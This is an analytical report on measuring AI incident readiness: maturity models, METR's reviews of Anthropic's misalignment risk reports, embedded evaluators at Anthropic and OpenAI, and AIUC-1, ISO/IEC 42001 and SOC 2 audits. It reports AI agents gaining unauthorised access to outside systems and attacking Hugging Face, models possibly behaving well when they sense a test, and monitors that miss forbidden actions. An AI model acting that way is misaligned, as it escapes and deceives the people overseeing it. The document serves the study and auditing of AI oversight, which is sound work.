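ISACA has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, responded to the European results by recommending an AI maturity model from the CMMI Institute, which ISACA owns.

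### Do higher scores mean fewer or shorter incidents?

A maturity score is useful for predicting incidents only if organisations with higher scores have fewer incidents or end them sooner. The Cloud Security Alliance instead supports its indicators by pointing to the subject experts who wrote and revised them, and to the hundreds of organisations that it says have used the older cloud model. That use suggests that security teams find the structure helpful, but it does not establish that a company at Level 4 contains an incident faster than one at Level 2.

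In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that researchers have criticised maturity models in general for oversimplifying and having too little empirical grounding. They built their own model on NIST's framework for managing AI risk, tried it out with start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, and left case studies for later work.

They also cite evidence that public commitments can go far beyond practice. In 2022, 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, specialist staff or published thinking on the subject, while 2% reported keeping a log of AI incidents. Similarly, in the ISACA results, European respondents were more likely than the worldwide sample to have worked on AI policy but less likely to have held an AI exercise. This is a reason not to use one as a substitute for the other, though a comparison of groups cannot show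 that policy work displaces exercises.

A proper test would record organisations' scores first and their incidents afterwards. Suppose that 20% of low-scoring organisations and 10% of high-scoring ones have a serious AI incident in a year. Researchers would need about 200 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An insurer or an industry body could run this test, although it would take much longer if serious incidents were rarer.

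Choosing what to count is harder. As with OpenAI's published cases, better monitoring can raise the count. Large companies may have both higher scores and more agents that can fail. Researchers could avoid some of this bias by planting the same forbidden actions in each organisation's systems and timing the response. They would still need to compare organisations of similar size that use AI in similar ways.

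A score could also lose its value once people start to rely on it. The alliance says each objective indicates broader maturity because an organisation that has achieved it has probably achieved other things at the same level. This is less likely to be true of a company that has worked through the list to impress a customer than of one that has never seen it.

### Self-assessment

The alliance says the first pass through its twelve categories takes 30 minutes, with a more detailed assessment against the objectives to follow. SANS expects its questionnaire to take about 10 minutes. HvS-Consulting's *SIM3 assessment & audit* estimates four weeks for analysis and two more for the report, though HvS sells these audits and has a reason to favour thorough ones.

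A quick self-assessment is fine for finding obvious gaps but much weaker as evidence for outsiders, because the people who answer may be assessing their own work. The alliance also lets organisations replace its indicators with others that represent the same level. This makes the model more useful internally, but two companies that both claim Level 3 may have met different conditions.

SANS tries to limit exaggeration by capping a score at 2 if the organisation cannot point to "a document, policy, or metric". The rule should stop people from claiming a high score based on good intentions. But it could penalise small companies that work well without much paperwork. One start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it feared a maturity model would overlook its AI ethics work because it had no written company-wide policies.

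Outside review helps with both problems, since an assessor can watch staff do a task they have never documented. ENISA combines self-assessment with review by other response teams. This costs less than a commercial audit but depends on reviewers being willing to criticise their peers.

### An average can hide a fatal gap

An organisation at Level 4 in eleven of the alliance's categories and Level 1 in incident response has an average of 3.75. A board that saw only this number would probably think the programme was in good shape. The alliance advises each organisation to set its own target for every category, which keeps a low level in incident response visible unless someone averages the levels.

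SIM3 certification deals with the problem more strictly. Open CSIRT Foundation's *SIM3* (2019) explains that the European certification scheme, which began in 2010, sets a minimum for each of the 44 parameters. Excellent tools therefore cannot make up for a missing process. The disadvantage is that a team can fail because of a minor parameter, so the minimums need careful thought. By 2019 the scheme had certified 40 teams.

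SANS groups its questions into three pillars: protecting AI, using AI for security, and governing AI. It uses averages, but the overall stage cannot be more than one stage above either the lowest pillar or the governance pillar.

These limits apply between pillars but not within them. Suppose a company has never attacked its AI systems and has no plan for their failure, so it scores 0 for red-teaming and 0 for incident response, but it scores 5 on each of the other 13 questions. Red-teaming belongs to the protection pillar and incident response to governance. If each pillar's score is the average of its five answers, those two pillars score 4 and the third scores 5. Neither limit applies, and the overall result is at least 4, one stage below the top, whatever weights SANS gives the pillars.

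A minimum score for each essential task would prevent this. In the earlier example, the bank would fail all five tasks and the travel company would fail on restoring its service if the minimum performance score were 1. Both companies would learn more from these results than from their averages.

### Choosing the next step

The best defence of maturity models, and the view the alliance takes, is that an organisation can use one to plan improvements without treating the score as a prediction. The alliance describes its levels as qualitative. It considers Levels 3 to 4 reasonable for many large organisations in the foundational and structural categories, and advises most organisations against aiming for Level 5 in most categories because of the cost. It recommends setting specific goals, such as reaching Level 4 in security monitoring within 12 months, and considers an annual reassessment reasonable.

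Open CSIRT Foundation's *SIM3 mentoring* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of SIM3 profile. Some set a minimum for certification or for membership of an international association of response teams. Others describe a path for growth, which a team can follow without comparing itself with other teams.

However, even a private plan depends on the levels being in a sensible order, and the best order may differ between organisations. Dotan and colleagues object that some AI ethics models put senior management's support last, although in small companies the founder often provides it first. Other models start with policy and then move to practice, while a small company may do the reverse.

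The order matters a great deal for the bank, which is at level 3 on SIM3's scale and would next need to have managers assess the plan regularly. They might require a drill, or spend a year improving the wording. A model could make a drill more likely by capping unrehearsed plans at 2, just as SANS caps undocumented practices at 2. The bank would then have to hold an exercise to return to level 3.

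## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A maturity score that a company gives itself is weak evidence for outsiders. Anthropic's risk reports are also self-assessments, though far more detailed, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July 2026.

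METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and only secondarily because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. Its assessment concentrates on Mythos 5 and an internal model that it calls Model 2. Anthropic bases the rating on eight claims, six of which concern the models' abilities, their alignment and the safeguards around them:

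- **Abilities:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm unnoticed.
- **Alignment:** Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It considers severe misalignment that it has missed very unlikely if it is pervasive, and expects little harm from any that appears only in certain contexts.
- **Safeguards:** monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. Against unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely".

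The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

The weakest point is pervasive misalignment, which the safeguards are only somewhat likely to stop. The overall risk is low only if such misalignment is very unlikely or the models are unable to do much with it. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges that each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely".

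Several moderate reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Four independent reasons that each halve the odds would together cut them to a sixteenth. But if all four depend on tests that a misaligned model could recognise and pass, together they may lower the odds little more than one would. Anthropic lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its analysis.

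### What METR saw and could not check

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before it announced wider access for METR on 15 October, so they did not have that access.

Reviewers who see only a document can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and whether the company has overlooked an obvious danger. They cannot rerun a monitor, tell whether the examples are typical, or search the company's logs for incidents the document omits. METR's verdict was therefore an expert judgement of Anthropic's argument, based on facts that Anthropic supplied.

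The internal version of the risk report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of a monitor's failures could help someone evade it. But if failures are more sensitive than successes, redaction will regularly make public reports look better than the unredacted versions. Readers should allow for this even when a company is acting in good faith.

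Weak monitoring also affects incident response metrics. Anthropic's report distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews what a model has already done, from blocking measures, such as isolated test environments and filters that stop an action. Asynchronous monitoring largely determines how soon staff discover an incident, and average detection times leave out the incidents it misses.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but it let METR publish a fairly harsh review without redactions. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes but kept all its conclusions. A right of veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers do not know whether a company has blocked others.

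Anthropic's risk report had already acknowledged some weaknesses, including evaluation awareness and the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed its models' intrusions into outside systems to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That statement predates METR's review, so it does not address METR's criticism of the evidence.

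### Why a correct conclusion may not support readiness

If a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it were misaligned, its developer does not have to prove that it is aligned. But this argument from limited capability no longer holds when the model improves or new tools let it do more.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% risk of catastrophe. If a more capable successor raises the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, or 50 times as high, even though neither alignment nor the safeguards have got worse.

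In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to make a confident assessment. The result suggests that evaluators were running out of tasks hard enough to show what the models could not do. It does not directly test METR's later verdict, because automating research is different from doing harm covertly.

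METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November after a more thorough assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low in this area too, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is another reason for caution.

METR published its review in October, 97 days after the date the review assessed. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR's agreement about the July models was therefore not a judgement about Anthropic's readiness for the models it had in October.

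The report may also have added little to what an informed reader already believed, because METR was not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose both weak and strong methods produce a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk is low. When the risk is high, weak methods still produce one 80% of the time, while strong methods do so only 5% of the time. The table shows how confident a reader should be that the risk is low after reading a reassuring report.

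| Confidence before reading | After a report based on weak methods | After a report based on strong methods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 53% | 95% |

A reader who starts out 90% confident in the report's conclusion, perhaps because the models seem too limited to do much harm, will agree with it whichever methods the developer used. The methods become important when a more capable model lowers that starting confidence to 50%. Strong methods can still support a decision to deploy, but weak ones leave the reader almost as unsure as before.

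In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. The report argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, indicated that the model was not capable enough.

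For incident response, not having had a catastrophe is different from being able to prevent or contain one. METR's verdict gives somewhat more support for using the July models than for relying on Anthropic to notice if a later model is misaligned.

### Five kinds of audit evidence

An auditor can get better evidence than a report. Suppose a developer claims that its staff can halt any agent within five minutes of an alert. The table ranks five kinds of evidence for this claim, from weakest to strongest.

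| Evidence | What the auditor gets | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A manager's word that staff can do it | The manager may be mistaken or optimistic |
| Document | A written procedure with names and steps | Staff may never have tried it |
| Chosen examples | Logs of three fast halts, selected by the company | The company may have left out slow or failed halts |
| Records the auditor samples | Thirty halts drawn at random from the full log | The log may be incomplete, or the next incident may be different |
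| Live test | An unannounced halt of a working agent, timed by the auditor | The result covers one agent on one day |

METR's October review relied on a document and the examples in it, so its evidence came from the middle of this ranking at best.

A random sample is much stronger evidence than examples the developer chose. Suppose a monitor misses half of all forbidden actions, and the developer has records of thousands of these actions. The developer could easily find ten that the monitor caught. If an auditor picked ten at random, the chance that the monitor had caught all of them would be about one in 1,000. But the auditor must sample from everything the agents did, because a log of alerts contains only what the monitor flagged.

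The auditor also has to check that the records are complete. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered from them a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

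Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The original statement had been honest but incomplete, and the error was discovered because an outsider was going to look at the records.

Random sampling would probably not have found the fourth incident. Even if each of the four incidents had appeared in 1,000 transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 from the whole collection would have had an 8% chance of including any of those transcripts. Auditors therefore need targeted searches to find rare events, in addition to random samples to estimate how often common ones occur.

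A live test provides evidence that a search of old records cannot. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports a similar result from a pilot exercise at OpenAI in October. Finding flaws is a good outcome if the developer repairs them and the auditor checks the repairs. But a test in March is weak evidence about monitoring in July, especially if the developer has changed its monitors or agents since.

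The ranking has exceptions. A statement that embarrasses the company, such as OpenAI's admission that staff let a test continue after an alert, can be more credible than a flattering set of logs. A badly designed live test can be less informative than a large sample of records. Auditors should usually combine several kinds of evidence and be suspicious if the evidence conflicts.

### When the auditor sees more than the public

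When an auditor gets better evidence, the public does not always get to see it. METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help competitors.

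METR saw detailed internal evidence, but because of redactions the public mostly had to rely on METR's interpretation of it. For the public, evidence that ranked as strong therefore counted only as a statement, although one from an outsider. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

The private material could considerably change a reader's impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, but a reader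 could easily have taken it to mean that a twofold speed-up was still some way off.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

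Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other outside evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

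On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope, and together they cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
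|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk across the company | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Limited access covering training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
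| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and possible delays | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will also study whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

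The Transluce terms are the most detailed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff will accept no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

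The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased research model. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. That may be enough if the committee acts, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She objects that the scopes are narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

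Conversations and messages may be the most valuable evidence about incident response. Some OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet, but formal responses to later alerts treated the events separately. An assessor who reads only official reports might learn when the company recorded an incident, but not when an employee first worried about it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. This seems fair. The pilots improve on testing a finished model from outside but are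 considerably weaker than the arrangement at Anthropic.

### Independence and expertise

An auditor can have access without being independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would usually have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone they were auditing.

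In its reviews, METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. This counts somewhat against the charge that it simply approves what the company does, but does not settle the matter, because an auditor can criticise details and still be reluctant to reach a conclusion that would lose it access or friendships. The usual precautions include declaring conflicts, keeping people away from cases involving their friends, and requiring a waiting period before they move between auditor and company. OpenAI has protocols for conflict disclosures and such "cool off periods".

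Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR is at Anthropic with the company's permission. Anthropic could withdraw that permission when an unfavourable report would matter most, although doing so would attract attention.

Johnson reports the criticism that developers rely on a few small nonprofits instead of established security firms. The criticism is right that the work is concentrated in a few organizations. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also evaluated models from both companies before release, attacked both companies' monitors and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. If METR consistently overlooks some kind of failure, it could miss that failure in its reviews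 of both companies.

Security firms have more experience investigating intrusions, preserving evidence and testing whether staff follow procedures. Small nonprofits may also be less able to protect the secrets they receive. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, which should help with staffing and security.

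Specialist evaluators reply that access and knowledge of AI matter more than a firm's size or reputation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Evaluators also have to recognise when a model is behaving well because it suspects it is being tested, and few conventional security firms have much experience of that.

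Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work. It says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its models, including whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. This reasoning also partly supports the critics, because security firms are good at checking these things and a developer could give them the same access.

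Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to divide the work. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, using methods adapted from auditing in other industries. Checking a claim that a model is not hiding its abilities requires specialists who can design tests and read the model's reasoning. A security firm could probably be better at checking a claim that staff halt a runaway agent within five minutes, if it can choose the agent and the time.

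## Certification under AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

METR took many pages to explain how far it trusted Anthropic's evidence. A certificate reduces this kind of judgement to a pass or a fail. To make this possible, a standard breaks each practice into requirements and lists the evidence needed for each, and an auditor checks whether the company has it.

In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response gives the example of an agent that might pay refunds without authorisation, and lists the evidence for this case under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. A company shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved payment tools, the agent's transaction limits and the records of its past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed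 its authority.

A pass-or-fail result is easy to compare across suppliers, but an agent that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that passed easily.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC, a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The certificate covers a specified agent system, including its tools and data connections. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and the details below come from the 15 July 2026 release.

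AIUC-1 calls for six kinds of test at least every three months:

- adversarial attacks, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks
- harmful outputs
- outputs outside the agent's intended purpose
- other high-risk outputs that the company has identified
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model invents
- tool calls that exceed the agent's authority

For the last five, the company must appoint expert third parties and should keep records of their qualifications and independence. The requirement on adversarial attacks mentions a third party only in its title. In practice, AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself, and outside auditors it has accredited check the company's controls.

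The company also tests the agent internally before it makes significant changes. AIUC's examples include choosing a new model, removing a guardrail and making any change that moves evaluation results by 10%. However, the next independent test could be almost three months after a model change. The requirements set no maximum success rate for attacks, so a buyer needs to ask what counted as a pass.

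AIUC-1 requires a written incident response plan for each of three kinds of failure: security and privacy breaches, harmful outputs, and hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. Each plan names the people in charge and explains how they will fix the problem. AIUC-1 recommends that the plans include a way to freeze the system and procedures for telling customers. The breach plan should also explain how staff will preserve logs and other evidence.

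None of the three plans has to include a rehearsal or a time limit for containment. The bank with the unrehearsed 60-page plan could probably meet these requirements. AIUC goes further in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, recommending that staff be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether the pause works. In AIUC-1 itself, the requirement for real-time intervention is optional.

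CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. A failed test puts the certificate at risk, but according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC has published no repair procedure or grace period. A customer therefore can't tell whether the company has a week or a quarter to fix the problem. Mindgard, which sells testing software, advises companies to ask their auditor before they start.

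### KPMG's interviewing agent

KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. CFO Dive reports that the certificate covers aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews KPMG's staff and turns their expertise into insights for client work and other uses.

An agent like this goes through five steps:

1. **Scope.** The company and its auditor complete a questionnaire about what the agent can do and how it works. CompliancePoint notes that an internal agent with limited data access needs fewer controls than one that serves customers. KPMG's agent talks only to staff, but they might mention clients' secrets, so controls on confidential data are presumably important.
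2. **Audit.** The auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for these audits. AIUC added a large set of controls for voice agents in January 2026, and some of these probably apply to aIQ Capture.
3. **Attack.** Testers send the agent thousands of adversarial prompts. Mindgard puts the library at more than 5,000 scenarios, many of which are variations on the same attack.
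4. **Decision.** AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. CompliancePoint estimates five to ten weeks for the whole process if a company already has AI governance in place.
5. **Maintenance.** Testing continues every quarter, and the company needs a new certificate after a year.

The public statements confirm that KPMG's agent was tested and certified. In KPMG's announcement, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said KPMG had put the agent through independent adversarial testing. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. The certificate also provides no evidence about KPMG's other AI tools. Before relying on it, a client would need to know which version the testers attacked, which flaws they found and whether KPMG has changed the agent since.

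### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard does not set a frequency for red-teaming or require an organisation's agents to withstand an attack. The organisation assesses its own risks and chooses its controls, and the auditor checks whether the choices are justified and whether staff follow them. A company that tests once a year could therefore pass if it had a good reason for that interval.

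The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Stage 1 covers documents and the system's design, and Stage 2 covers how well the system works. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full reassessment before it expires.

At Stage 1, an auditor from the certification company LRQA reviews the scope, the risk assessment, the chosen controls and the records of internal audits and management reviews. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* adds that someone else must review the results before Stage 2 is confirmed. At Stage 2, the auditor looks for evidence that staff follow the policies, usually by interviewing them and following a sample of records.

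If a company has 40 AI systems and has never red-teamed four of them, an auditor who picks five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. Auditors can do better by choosing the riskiest systems, but they depend on the company's inventory to identify them.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. These cover auditors' knowledge of AI, the time an audit should take, surveillance, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006*, 2025). National accreditation bodies check that certifiers comply. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires a certifier to have a legally enforceable agreement with each client and keep control of its decisions to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate.

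AIUC-1 certification provides evidence about one agent, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification provides evidence about the organisation that manages it. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to check for both.

### Evidence for one date and for a period

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, such as those that protect customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs these reports. There are two types:

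- **Type I** covers a single date. The accountant judges whether the company has suitably designed controls in place on that day.
- **Type II** covers a period, usually between three and twelve months. The accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout it, and lists any exceptions.

The difference matters for red-teaming because it is supposed to be repeated. A Type I report dated 31 March could confirm that a company has a testing schedule, a written method and a contract with a red team, but not that it keeps to the schedule. A Type II report for the whole year could confirm that too, because the accountant would look for evidence from every quarter. But a Type II report for three months might include only one quarterly test, so a buyer should check the length of the period as well as the type.

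According to Zeltser, ordinary SOC 2 reports do not cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as combined assurance for AI agents. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

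### Four reports with two problems

Suppose a company promises to red-team its refund agent four times a year. On 31 December, an auditor finds four reports, dated 15 February, 15 May, 15 August and 15 November. If the auditor only counts the reports, they will conclude that the company kept its promise.

The May report describes a serious flaw that lets customers persuade the agent to exceed its refund limit. Nobody has repaired it in the 230 days since. The August test covered version 4 of the agent, which the company had replaced with version 5 on 1 July. Version 5 therefore handled refunds for 137 days before anyone red-teamed it, and 184 days passed between useful tests, about twice the promised interval.

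The table shows what each scheme would probably conclude, assuming that its scope includes this agent and its red-teaming.

| Scheme | Retired version | Unrepaired flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The August test does not count for version 5, so the company has missed the three-month limit | The flaw needs an owner and a repair date; AIUC decides whether the certificate survives |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company broke its own procedure, which is a nonconformity | Probably another nonconformity, and a major one if it casts doubt on the whole system |
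| SOC 2 Type I, dated 31 March | Not covered, because it happened later | Not covered, because it happened later |
| SOC 2 Type II, for the full year | An exception in the report | An exception, and perhaps a qualified opinion |

AIUC runs the quarterly tests, so it would have a good chance of noticing the wrong version if the company had told it about the change. Its rule on repairs is weaker because AIUC-1 calls for deadlines based on severity but sets no maximum. A company could set next summer as the deadline for fixing the refund flaw and arguably comply.

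Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor normally accepts a plan to correct a minor nonconformity, and the certificate stays valid. A major nonconformity can lead to suspension if the company does not correct it in time. The result also depends on what the company promised. If its procedure had required only one test a year, the August mistake might not have counted against it.

A SOC 2 Type II report would probably be the most informative for a buyer because it describes the exceptions. Under the other schemes, the buyer might have a certificate that looks the same as before.

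All of this assumes that the auditor finds the problems. An auditor who read only two of the four reports, chosen at random, would have a one-in-six chance of missing both the May and August reports. Reading all four is worth the extra time, but the auditor also needs other records. The August report may look perfect until the auditor compares its version number with the deployment records, and the auditor needs the repair log to learn that the May flaw is still there.

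### Who pays and who profits

In all three schemes, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. Zeltser also warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

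AIUC also has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the conflict exists at every step. Certified companies can have more than one role too. KPMG is joining the consortium that helps to shape AIUC-1, and Dattani said its certification opened the door to "a broader assurance relationship".

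According to Mindgard, a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, possibly with a bonus when losses are low. If so, this weakens the reply from AIUC's founders that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict because they lose money when certified agents fail.

As an invented example, suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC earns a $15,000 commission, plus $5,000 if there are no large claims. If the agent causes a $1 million loss, the insurer loses about $900,000 before costs, while AIUC loses only its $5,000 bonus. Repeated losses could persuade the insurer to end the arrangement, which would hurt AIUC much more, but AIUC still has less incentive to refuse a risky agent than a company insuring it with its own money would.

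The safeguards differ as well:

- **AIUC-1:** outside auditors assess the controls, and AIUC publishes the standard and its changes. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgement. But no outside body accredits the auditors.
- **ISO/IEC 42001:** the standard's publisher does not issue certificates, and accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, who may not act as consultants on the systems they certify. TÜV NORD's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* also requires that whoever decides on a suspension did not carry out the audit.
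- **SOC 2:** the accountant must follow the profession's independence rules and can face discipline for breaking them.

The ISO arrangement separates the roles best but produces the least evidence about any particular agent. AIUC could keep its technical tests but let an independent body accredit auditors and decide on certificates, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. The joint offering with the AICPA may improve the audits, but accountants' independence rules do not bind AIUC.

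### What insurers can learn from the measures

Insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set premiums and terms, according to *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026). The voice AI company ElevenLabs bought the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

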